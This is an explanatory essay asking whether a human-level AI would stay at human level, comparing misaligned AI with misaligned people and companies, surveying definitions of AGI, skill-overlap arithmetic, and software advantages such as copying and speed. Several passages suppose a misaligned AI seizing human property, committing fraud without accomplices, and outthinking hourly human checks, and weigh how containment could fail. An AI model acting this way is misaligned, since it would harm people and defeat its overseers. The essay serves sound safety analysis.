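# Would "human-level" AI stay at human level for long?

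## The comparison with misaligned people and companies, and the objection to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is misaligned when it pursues aims that conflict with those of the people it should serve. The harm a misaligned AI could do depends on its abilities, and the obvious comparison for one about as capable as a human is a misaligned human. Thieves, fraudsters and companies that profit at the public's expense exist everywhere, and most societies keep most of them in check. Some writers conclude that a misaligned AI of human ability would be manageable. Others object that an AI that matched people in every field would already be more capable than any person and would not stay at that level for long.

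Set out in steps, the argument from comparison is this:

1. A misaligned AI of human ability has about as much power to do harm as a misaligned person or company.
2. Societies contain most misaligned people and companies, through law, through competition, and because rule-breakers lose the benefits of dealing with everyone else.
3. The AI stays about as powerful as a person or company for as long as society has to contain it.
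4. Society can therefore probably contain the AI.

The conclusion depends on the third step, which usually goes unstated. The conclusion is also only probable because of the word "most" in the second step, since societies that restrain most fraudsters still suffer from the rest.

### Vocabulary

Most current AI systems are models, programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, a computer runs the model on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until its outputs score well on some measure. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run many copies of the model. Each running copy is called an instance. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

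A person is one mind in one body, but "the AI" can mean the weights, a single instance, or all the instances running at a given moment. Comparing it with a person gives a different result for each meaning.

"Human level" means roughly the ability of a human being, but the term is vague unless it specifies which human and which tasks. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues asked AI experts when it would arrive, they defined it as the ability to do almost any job at least as well as an adult human, as he explains in the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Bostrom, 2015). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser standard, roughly the ability of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Some authors set the standard for AGI much higher. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, applies the term to systems that are smarter than humans, autonomous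 and general, so an AGI exceeds people by definition.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Katja Grace's notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, 2014). Some authors also require that it outperform large groups of experts.

### The case for the comparison

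The economist Robin Hanson wrote *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) after a workshop where some two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had missed the larger point. Someone forced to emigrate, he argued, would look for a country that had a use for their skills, sold what they needed cheaply and kept predation in check, rather than choose one by reading surveys of its people's values. The same tests apply to the immigrants a country should want to admit, and in Hanson's view to robots. If humans and robots share a law that both find acceptable, and each side gets what it wants mainly by trade, then people need not care much exactly what the robots want. On this view, strangers who live together are ordinarily misaligned, and law makes that tolerable. In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that people became far better at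 coordinating on large scales over the last few centuries, and that rates of war and theft fell greatly as a result.

Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that even particularly evil people mostly do nothing very objectionable, because it would not be in their interest. An AI's values therefore don't need to match human values closely, as long as they fall within the range where ordinary incentives keep behavior acceptable. Grace adds that this range is probably narrower for more capable creatures, though she does not think it vanishes.

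She also gives the best reason to think that one human-level mind is weak. She argues that human power comes mostly from society and only slightly from individual intelligence. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from across the oceans because he benefits from the discoveries of millions of other people and the institutions that coordinate them. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with a scientist as brilliant as John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat smarter than a person would be in a similar position. It might save one research project a good deal of effort, but it would not outdo a society, and its influence would depend on people granting it property, legal rights, a job or a hearing, all of which they could refuse.

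Grace's argument is about one mind or a few, and her own concessions limit how far it extends. Her best guess is that AI systems would beat humans at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She also leaves open that a set of AI systems, together more capable than a large number of people, could make great progress.

Other defenders look at how powerful agents coexist. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to predict that a misaligned AGI would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, and would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate them. It bases this forecast on patterns found among agents who are powerful relative to each other. In *Can humanity live with a misaligned ASI?*, Matuschak summarises a version by Kevin Lacker, who starts from the point that companies and governments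 are already smarter and more powerful than any individual. Lacker suggests that people could set AI systems to compete with one another and impose rules such as a ban on violence. Matuschak sees no particular reason why a balance of power among AI systems should protect humans, and he thinks such rules would be very hard to apply in practice.

Most of this reasoning assumes that neither side is vastly stronger than the other, and Hanson is unusual in saying what he expects once that stops being true. He separates an early to intermediate era, in which robots are not vastly more capable than humans, from a later one in which they are. In the later era humans would resemble retirees abroad, with no skills to offer but with property to live on, and their safety would rest on the robots' using the same law among themselves as they use with people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply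 to Hanson, begins from the opposite intuition, that law would protect people only while AI was about as weak as they are. The author had since changed their mind somewhat, but the reply sets out the worry clearly. At first glance, a creature able to seize a human's property would do so whenever

*V* − *C* > *P*,

where *V* is the value of the property, *C* the cost of stealing it and *P* the value of whatever the human would have produced with it. Among people of similar strength theft is costly and the victim's work is worth having. A far more capable AI would make *P* small by comparison with what it could do with the same resources, and unless law kept *C* high the inequality would often hold. The case for the comparison is good for as long as parity lasts, so a great deal depends on how long that is.

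### Two separate claims

The objection contains two claims, and people often run them together:

- Claim A: an AI at human level in every field already exceeds any person.
- Claim B: such an AI would not stay near human level.

Claim A concerns the day human-level AI arrives. Nobody is competent at every trade and every science, so a machine that is at least as good as a human at each mental skill will be much better than any actual human at many of them. It may then look "very super-human" rather than human-level, as Grace wrote for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of current AI methods, also hypothesizes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass human intelligence, because computers have further technological advantages over brains.

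If claim A is true, the first step of the argument is wrong about people. It may still be right about companies, which societies live with even though they too are more capable than any person. Anyone who relies on claim A alone has to show that the AI is also more capable than a company, or that the means of containing companies would not work on it. Claim B is an objection to the third step, and it could undermine both comparisons, because a system that keeps improving may surpass companies as well as people.

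Claim A could hold while claim B failed if engineers built a system that matched a competent professional in every field and no one could then improve on it. A member of Grace's reading group sketched a roughly similar machine, designed to stay at its original level: its mind would be built into fixed-purpose chips that it could not rewrite, it would have no radio or network connection, and it would need replacement power cells that humans kept under guard. If every developer built only such machines and never made them more capable, AI would remain at human level indefinitely. Each machine would still be competent in medicine, law and engineering at once, as no person is.

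Claim B could also be true without claim A. Grace's notes distinguish a machine that does a task as well as a human at any price from one that does it at the price of a human. Suppose a machine of the first kind has the abilities of a median adult, so it doesn't know surgery or tax law. It works at human speed and costs so much to run that only one instance exists. This machine would not outperform people in general, and any town would have people who could outwit it. If the next year's model far surpassed the best human scientists, claim B would be true of AI even though claim A was never true of the first machine.

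Which claim is true also affects when safeguards might fail. If A is true, safeguards designed for a human employee may be inadequate from the first day. If only B is true, the same safeguards could pass every test at first and fail later, after people had come to trust them.

AI could be dangerous even if neither claim is true. Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that an AI need not surpass people at every task to become a major threat, and he lists strategic reasoning, persuasion, research on new technologies, coding and hacking among the abilities that matter. A system far ahead of people in a few of these abilities and behind them in others would not be human-level in every field, but it could still do great damage.

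### What could change after arrival

Claim B is ambiguous until it is clear what would change, and there are at least three quite different possibilities.

The owners of a model, or the model itself if it had access to computers, might run more instances or run them faster. This would increase the total amount of work, even though the weights would stay the same and no instance would have a better idea than the original could have had with enough time. Another member of the reading group roughly estimated that if one very clever human with completely alien values supplied 0.001% of the world's productive capacity, the world would become something like 0.001% worse for everyone else. The member thought the true figure would be lower, since there are gains from trade and majorities can suppress minorities. By the same arithmetic, a thousand equally productive instances would supply the equivalent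 of 1% of the world's existing capacity, and a hundred thousand would match all of it, with none of them cleverer than the first. Grace's argument about single minds does not address this weakness in step 1.

A system might also rewrite its own instructions, tools, code or weights. People learn, but they cannot redesign their own neurons. The reading-group member who proposed the fixed chips said this is why humans do not make themselves superintelligent, and wanted the machine to have the same limitation.

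Finally, somebody else might build a better model. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, cites exponential growth in investment, hardware quality and software efficiency, and the chance that new methods will bring sudden leaps. AI systems can contribute to this work without altering themselves. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the field had not yet reached self-improving AI but had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" (quoted by Béchard in Scientific American). Clark was describing AI that helps build its successor, with people still involved.

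The differences matter because different measures would stop each kind of change. Limiting compute holds down the number of copies, and locking the weights and code prevents a system from altering itself. Only a general halt among developers could prevent a rival laboratory from building its next model. A particular misaligned AI might therefore stay at human level for its whole existence while AI as a field moved far past it. The danger from that AI would then depend partly on its successors. Trustworthy successors could help people contain it. If they were misaligned too, they would be the bigger problem, and experience of containing the older system would be a poor guide to containing them.

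### From Turing's lecture to Bostrom's train

Some people expected machines to surpass humans before the phrase "artificial intelligence" existed. Turing, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, said machines would probably outstrip human powers soon after they began to think. He noted that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. The statistician I. J. Good added in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that human-level AI leads quickly to AI above human level. *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) gave a biological reason to expect this. It described the human level as an accident of evolution rather than a natural plateau for intelligence, because it depends on such things as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can pass through the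 birth canal.

The best-known image comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, in which AI is a train that passes Humanville Station without stopping. In a talk the following year, he explained it by picturing intelligence as a line that starts at zero. Many years of hard work take AI to the level of a mouse, many more to that of a chimpanzee, and still more to that of the village idiot, but the remaining distance to the physicist Edward Witten is very short. People tend instead to picture the village idiot and Witten at opposite ends of the line. Bostrom's evidence is that Witten's brain resembles that of Kanzi, an ape who mastered 200 word-symbols. He argues that the roughly 250,000 generations since their last common ancestor were too few for evolution to build complicated new machinery, so fairly minor changes must account for the whole difference in what the two can do.

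That is evidence that small changes in a brain can have large effects. It is weaker evidence about how fast engineers will find the corresponding changes in a machine, a doubt Grace raises. Some of the differences between humans and other apes may be aids to communication, which would not help here, and AI researchers might find any powerful insight at a different point in their progress. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation, Bostrom says he has no strong opinion about how long human-level machines will take to arrive, but he expects superintelligence "shortly thereafter".

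*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical paper, quotes Bostrom's 2002 sentence and asks which human level a machine would have to pass before runaway growth began. Human intelligence covers a range of abilities, and according to the paper there is no reason to think that any part of that range is a tipping point. Bostrom could accept much of this, since his image of a train passing through a station also depends on the human level not being special. That leaves no particular reason to expect AI either to stop or to accelerate there. Claim B would be true even if AI passed the human level at a steady pace. How soon AI was far beyond that level would depend on how narrow the range of human ability is, and on whether AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

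## What "human level" means when it covers every field

Claim A is that an AI at human level in every field would already exceed any person. The claim is almost automatically true under some definitions of human level and false under others. A definition has to specify which humans set the standard, how many tasks a system must pass, and whether strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. Researchers have answered these questions so differently that an AGI would resemble a well-educated adult under one definition and have the skills of a whole city's professionals under another.

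### Which humans set the standard

Much recent work starts from a scale that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They rate a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks where it reaches a given standard. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat beats an unskilled human, a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. They think that AGI, as many people have used the term, best fits their Competent level, meaning at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, with physical work excluded.

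Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill. For written English, Morris and colleagues would compare a system with people who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, the standard for tax law is the median tax lawyer, and the standard for reading X-rays is the median person who can read them, though the median adult can do neither. Nobody has the skills of a median practitioner in most fields, so a Competent AGI would, by definition, cover more fields than any living person.

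Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* why somemight prefer this comparison. Current language models can do things most people can't, such as win gold at the mathematical Olympiad, but he doesn't find it very interesting that a system beats randomly selected people, because employers hire specialists for most jobs.

A later DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), uses a very different standard. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculating the share of the sample that each system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on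 each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

A system just above the median on all ten faculties would not be superhuman. If the faculties were independent, one person in 1,024 (one in 2¹⁰) would do as well. The true share must be higher, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a large town would have many such people. At the 99th percentile on all ten, the same calculation gives one person in 10²⁰. Correlation makes the true share far higher, but such people would still be very rare.

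*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds that person's versatility and proficiency. It expressly rejects the "superhuman aggregate" of everything such adults know between them, and says it is defining human-level AI, not an AI that could do the work of an economy. Its test of general knowledge ranges from what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete to the aims of the Congress of Vienna. A machine could pass it and know no more tax law than an educated layman. Still, a person who got full marks on everything would be unusually accomplished, as the paper acknowledges, since few graduates have mastered every subject on the test.

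Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe an AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, performing at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the Competent level of Morris and colleagues, but that level refers to the median skilled practitioner, which is a very different standard. It is unclear which median they mean. Under either standard, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because current models are superhuman in many respects and lack only generality.

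Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar for superintelligence. It would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They add briefly that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but above that level in none, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. This is very nearly claim A, but it is a point about terminology and offers no new evidence. The three DeepMind papers are also not independent, since Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-authored all of them.

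The strictest standard makes the question trivial. One of the sample definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is that AGI arrives when an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Like Aguirre's definition, this one includes claim A.

### Most tasks, or all of them

Morris and colleagues require an AI to perform "most" tasks but decline to give a percentage. They expect it to be very high but probably short of 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. They also leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom Todd quotes, requires an AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly everything cognitive. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Atoosa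 Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scale treats systems as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. They propose five levels of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered.

In her notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, Grace considered a looser standard, by which a machine might count as human-level if it were competitive with a human, with some superhuman talents and some gaps. She set the idea aside because a company may already pay more for a microscope than for a worker, and nobody fears that the microscope will shape the future. But she warned that predictions about human-level AI might hold for a machine before it met the full definition.

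Her warning matters for containment. A system that fails 5% of all tasks could fail at comforting a child and interpreting dance, or at keeping track of a plan for a month. The second failure would do much more to limit what a misaligned system could achieve. Someone planning safeguards would therefore want to know which tasks the system fails, and "most tasks" doesn't specify that.

### Averages and weakest skills

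Hendrycks and colleagues turn their definition into a score by adding up results for ten abilities, each worth 10%. On their tests, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning and six for hearing. It scored four each for vision, working memory and retrieving stored knowledge without making things up, three for speed, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

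An average score can hide a zero of that kind. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI could score 90% and still be unable to form lasting memories, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. Developers also work around such gaps, for example by including an entire codebase in the instructions to a model that cannot store memories. This looks like memory until a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

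A total of 100% also shows only the minimum a system can do, because each ability can earn at most ten points. A system that has just mastered school calculus and one that proves new theorems could therefore earn the same marks for mathematics.

The opposite approach is to judge a system by its weakest skill. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. A system's score for each family is its lowest score on any set of tests in that family, and it reaches a level only if every family passes the threshold. A system with no lasting memory would fail, however high its average. But the paper also requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement at the level it labels AGI. A machine that stayed at human level could not qualify as AGI, so this definition builds in much of claim B.

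### The profile of current systems

The unevenness has become more striking as AI's strongest abilities have improved. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026 that AI systems can so far produce only at great expense. One is a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time when an outside force is included. Others include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many in a form a computer can check, and a translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. An AI also found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that would let a user gain privileges they should not have. Some of these are only candidate results, but no individual could do all of this in a year.

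*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) reports that in March 2026 AI models still had difficulty applying common sense, updating what they knew, producing genuinely new explanations and understanding people's minds and feelings. AI results in mathematics now cast some doubt on the point about new explanations, though a proof is a narrower achievement than an explanation of how something in the world works. The paper also stresses metacognition, the habit of monitoring one's own performance and correcting it, which lets a person recover from a run of mistakes that would defeat a machine that is better at every separate step.

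Human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations, so an employer can reasonably assume that someone who passed a bar exam will remember last week's meeting. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that such expectations mislead people about AI because its skills come from different processes than human skills do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI greatly improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Small changes in wording can also turn a success into a failure. Knowing that such a system is human-level on average does little to help the people who must contain it predict what it will do next.

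### Why all the skills rarely reach human level together

Grace (2015) points out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, it will be far past human level in many of them by the time it reaches human level in all of them. A human-level AI built in 2015, for example, would have been much better than people at arithmetic.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that eleven skills make up all human ability. People's performance in each skill follows a bell curve, and the human range runs from three standard deviations below the median to three above. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ. About two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the median.) AI improves by one standard deviation a year in every skill. It reaches the human median in the first skill in year 0, in the second in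 year 1, and so on until the eleventh in year 10.

Every skill takes six years to cross the range. The first leaves it in year 3 and the last does not enter it until year 7, so there is no moment at which the system is within the human range at everything. In year 5 its average skill is exactly at the human median, but two of its skills are already beyond the top of the range and two have yet to reach the bottom. The general rule, if all skills take equally long to cross, is

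time at human level in all skills = crossing time − spread of arrival dates.

Here the crossing time is six years and the spread is ten. Subtracting the second from the first gives −4, which means the first skill leaves the human range four years before the last one enters it.

The definitions discussed above pick out different dates in the same history:

| Standard | Year in which the AI meets it | Skills already beyond the human range |
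|---|---|---|
| Median level in six of the eleven skills | 5 | 2 |
| Median level averaged over all skills | 5 | 2 |
| Median level in ten skills | 9 | 6 |
| Median level in all eleven | 10 | 7 |
| 90th percentile in all eleven | about 11.3 | 9 |

If a system counts as human-level only when its weakest skill reaches the human median, seven of its skills will already be above the human range by then. Using the average of its skills instead would move the date five years earlier, when the system is still worse than almost everyone at two of them.

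Slower progress would not change this. If AI improved at half the speed in every skill, the crossing time would double to twelve years, but the spread would double to twenty, and the gap would grow to eight. There is a gap whenever the distance between the AI's best skill and its worst is wider than the human range. This is true even if AI abilities rise together, as they tend to. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found many of them highly correlated with the amount of compute used in a model's initial training. In the illustration, all eleven skills rise at the same rate, and the first still arrives ten years before the last.

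Other assumptions matter more. About one person in 740 lies above the top of the range in this illustration.

The best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the median if the bell curve held that far. Moving the top of the range there raises the crossing time to 9.3 years and shrinks the gap to about eight months. The choice of skills also matters. If we counted only the middle five skills, where the system reaches the median between years 3 and 7, the spread would be four years and the system would be within the human range at all five for two years. A long stay at human level is therefore most plausible for a short list of similar skills and least plausible for "every field".

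### One mind with every field

An AI exactly as good as the median practitioner in every field would still be worse than half of all tax lawyers at tax law and half of all chemists at chemistry. To equal or beat every person at everything, it would have to be as good as the best human in each field. But no person could match the median-level AI in every field, and the value of that breadth depends on how often a task needs several fields at once.

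*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Jones, gives a reason to think that such tasks are common. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and narrower experts depend more on teams. Jones modelled this formally and compared the model with records of inventors. Over time, inventors became older at their first invention, more specialised and more reliant on teamwork. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in areas with a deeper stock of knowledge, which fits his explanation, although the age at first invention varied surprisingly little between fields.

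An AI competent in every field would avoid much of this burden. If it takes a person ten years to become competent in a field, someone who starts at 18 and needs four fields will be 58 before they can begin work that combines them. A project that needs ten fields usually needs ten people, and any of the 45 pairs among them may have to explain things to each other, which a single AI would not have to do.

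A system at human level in every field might also notice connections between fields that specialists miss. A chemist stuck on a problem that immunologists solved years ago can ask one of them for help, but only if she suspects that immunology is relevant. A hundred fields make 4,950 pairs, and many of those pairs may have nobody competent in both.

We can't tell from Jones's evidence how large the saving would be, because he measured how human inventors adapt to the burden, and cheaper communication or changes in research funding could also have enlarged teams. His argument also applies less clearly to an AI at exact parity, because he describes the burden of reaching the frontier of knowledge, and the median practitioner of a field is often some way behind it. Breadth at that level would help most with applied problems whose parts are each routine. An AI at the level of a leading expert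 in every field would gain far more in research, but Genewein and colleagues would arguably call it superintelligent.

A misaligned agent with broad skills would also need fewer accomplices. A fraud that needs an accountant, a programmer and a lawyer usually needs three willing people, any of whom may lose their nerve or go to the police. An AI with all three skills would not have to recruit anybody. Dependence on accomplices is part of what restrains dishonest people, and the first step of the argument from comparison assumes that this restraint is present.

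### Judgement, teams and tools

Knowing every field is different from having good judgement in any. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a similar point about tests by the AI researcher François Chollet: benchmarks measure skill, and developers can achieve skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. This is a serious objection when applied to current systems. It has less force against claim A, which concerns an AI that really is at human level in every field. A machine that knows all the case law but gives bad advice has not matched the median lawyer. The objection is therefore a reason to expect human-level AI later, but it doesn't settle what that AI could do once it existed.

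Tests within separate fields might miss whether an AI can combine them. An AI could pass a fair examination in law and another in medicine and still handle a medical negligence case badly. Burnell and colleagues include problem solving and social cognition among their ten faculties partly to see how well a system uses several basic abilities together, and Morris and colleagues would test whether it can learn new skills and knows when to ask for help. The breadth argument also requires the AI to match humans at combining fields, which separate scores for each field would not establish.

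Another reply is that people already combine fields by working together. The AI of exact parity would know as much as a very large consultancy but do only one person's work at a time, so it would have no advantage on a job that the consultancy's staff could divide neatly among themselves. But anyone who compares the AI with an organisation because no individual can match it has already accepted claim A.

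Tools complicate the comparison further. Anyone with a search engine can look up facts in every field, so stored knowledge is less of an advantage than it was a century ago. Burnell and colleagues would therefore give human and AI test-takers access to the same tools. They also prefer to test an AI system with its built-in tools included, though they admit that this resembles saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Genewein and colleagues note that better technology and education make people more capable, so the human standard keeps rising. They limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010 because, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task.

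### Kelly's denial that intelligence is a ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of a human level. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but humans outperform it at other mental tasks. Kelly criticises Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a line.

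*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that we can meaningfully compare intelligence even if it has many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball requires running, throwing, hitting and judging pitches, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them. Likewise, one mind can be more intelligent than another by being better in every dimension. A reader commented that we know a centre fielder's component skills and can measure them objectively, but can't do the same for intelligence. That is a fair reason to doubt any claim to have tested everything, but we can still compare a machine with people on the skills we can list.

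Kelly's point that intelligence has many dimensions in fact supports the overlap rule. The more separate abilities there are, the less likely a machine is to be near human level in all of them at once. According to the Princeton post, machines will surpass people gradually, in one dimension after another, and for a long period each side will be better at some things. That would make it hard to identify a date when the machine is the equal of a person, which is as much a problem for the comparison with misaligned people as for the objection to it.

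Kelly also predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions but that no one entity will do everything we do better. If he is right, claim A is false. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class outperform the human body at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly argues that engineers must trade one quality against another, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that the trade-offs on evolved brains need not limit machines.

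Even if Kelly is right about trade-offs, the conclusion does not follow. Claim A compares a general AI with people, not with specialised machines, so the AI could lose to a chess program at chess and to a calculator at arithmetic and still be better than every person at both. Kelly's prediction has also become harder to defend for mental work than for physical work, since a single model now writes, programs and does advanced mathematics. But the prediction has not failed, because GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory, which is the sort of gap he would expect. If some such gap always remains, no AI will reach human level in every field, although one might in most fields.

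His last objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No mind could work out how cells age just by reading every paper on the subject, because the necessary data do not exist until somebody does the experiments. This limits the breadth argument, because an AI that combined every field could choose better experiments and would need fewer meetings to plan them, but it would still have to wait for the results.

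## Copying, shared learning and speed

An AI that only matched a competent professional in every field would still be software, so its owners could pause it, copy it, run it faster or move it to another building without making it any smarter. This further supports claim A, because people can't be paused, copied or run faster.

### Advantages that need no extra skill

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. A model can take in and put out information very quickly. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for a book of 100,000 words, while current models take in several books in seconds. Engineers can also speed up internal processing by shortening each step of a calculation or running many steps side by side. Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's models have memorised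 large parts of the internet. The memory advantage is only partly realised so far, since working memory was one of GPT-5's weaker abilities on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues.

The remaining advantages exist because software is separate from the machine that runs it. A model can move from one computer to another, perhaps in the middle of a task. Its owners can copy it without loss, and the copy can include everything the original has seen and done in its current session. They can pause an instance for a year and resume it where it stopped, even in mid-sentence. Instances can also share recordings of their experience and, if their weights are identical, the weight changes computed from each one's experience.

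Digital hardware also has drawbacks. Analog computation could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals to interact with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues also cite an argument by N. Lawrence that slow communication has been good for people. Because we can tell each other so little of what we think, we have to form compact models of the world and of other minds. A machine that exchanges vast amounts of data may never need to form such models, and might be worse at it. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems many human concepts anyway, though Genewein and colleagues are unsure that this is enough.

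Most of these advantages were listed before today's AI systems existed. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, listed serial and parallel speed as hardware advantages, and copying, perfect co-operation, better communication and transfer of skills as co-operative ones. He added human handicaps that a digital mind might escape, such as faulty rules of thumb and thinking distorted by social motives. A commentary on his article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" to the claim that advantages like these could be significant and possibly decisive. Showing that they would be decisive, rather than only significant, would require estimates of how large each one is.

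Sotala's distinction between serial and parallel speed matters for such estimates. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, a thousand copies would finish it about 9.9 times as fast as one instance, and no number of copies could finish it more than ten times as fast. A single instance running ten times faster would reach that limit without any coordination, as long as it never had to wait for the outside world. It would do a year of desk work in about five weeks. If a human guard checked on it every hour, it would have ten hours' worth of thinking between checks.

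### Passing skills from one AI to another

Geoffrey Hinton has done the most to make copying central to the comparison with brains. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he calls computation "mortal" when it depends on the quirks of one piece of analog hardware, because the knowledge is lost with the hardware. A younger machine can acquire that knowledge only by learning to mimic the older one's outputs, which he calls slow and painful. Digital computation avoids this problem because the same model can run on any suitable machine. In the summary of a lecture announced in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he notes that this requires a lot of energy and precise manufacturing.

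AI systems with the same weights have the same skills, so copying a model's weights copies everything it has learned. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. A law firm has to train each tax lawyer separately, but a developer that trains a model in tax law gets the skill in every copy it runs.

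Copying weights doesn't work between different models, because a weight has meaning only within the network it was trained in. To move a skill from one model to another, a developer usually has the first produce a large number of outputs and trains the second to imitate them, a method called distillation. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits of information, so the first model would have to write more than 90 billion tokens to convey as many bits as the file of weights contains. One skill needs far fewer, and the developer can also train the second model on the probabilities the first assigned to every possible token, which convey more than the chosen token alone. But someone still has to pay for the second model's training and check the result, so a misaligned AI at one company could not simply copy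 its abilities into a rival company's model.

Lessons that an instance learns on the job are harder still to pass on. Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it, so an instance that has spent a week on a company's accounts holds what it learned only in its context, the running text of the session. Its owners can copy the instance and its context to get a second one that knows the accounts equally well. To merge it with an instance that spent the week on the company's contracts, they would have to put both texts into one context, which may not have room. The usual solution is to have the instance write notes, which any model can read. But the notes leave out whatever the instance did not think to mention, as handover documents between human colleagues do.

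The alternative is to put the lessons into the weights. Hinton gives the example of thousands of identical agents that each study different data. Each agent works out how its data would change every weight, a computer averages these changes, and all the agents apply the average. They stay identical, and each has in effect learned from the data the others studied. Claremont McKenna College quotes him as saying that this is why chatbots "can learn thousands of times more than any one person".

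This works very well during training, when every piece of data comes with some measure of what a better output would have been, but a week of ordinary work often provides no such measure. Further training can also damage other skills. Many skills depend on the same weights, so a change that improves bookkeeping may worsen something unrelated. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. Genewein and colleagues list learning without it as one of the abilities that an AGI would need and current systems lack.

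A recording of someone else's actions is sometimes not enough for learning how to act. Suppose a doctor gives a drug only to patients who look frail, and the records don't mention frailty. An AI that learned only from the records wouldn't know why the doctor gave each patient the drug, and might conclude that the drug kills people.

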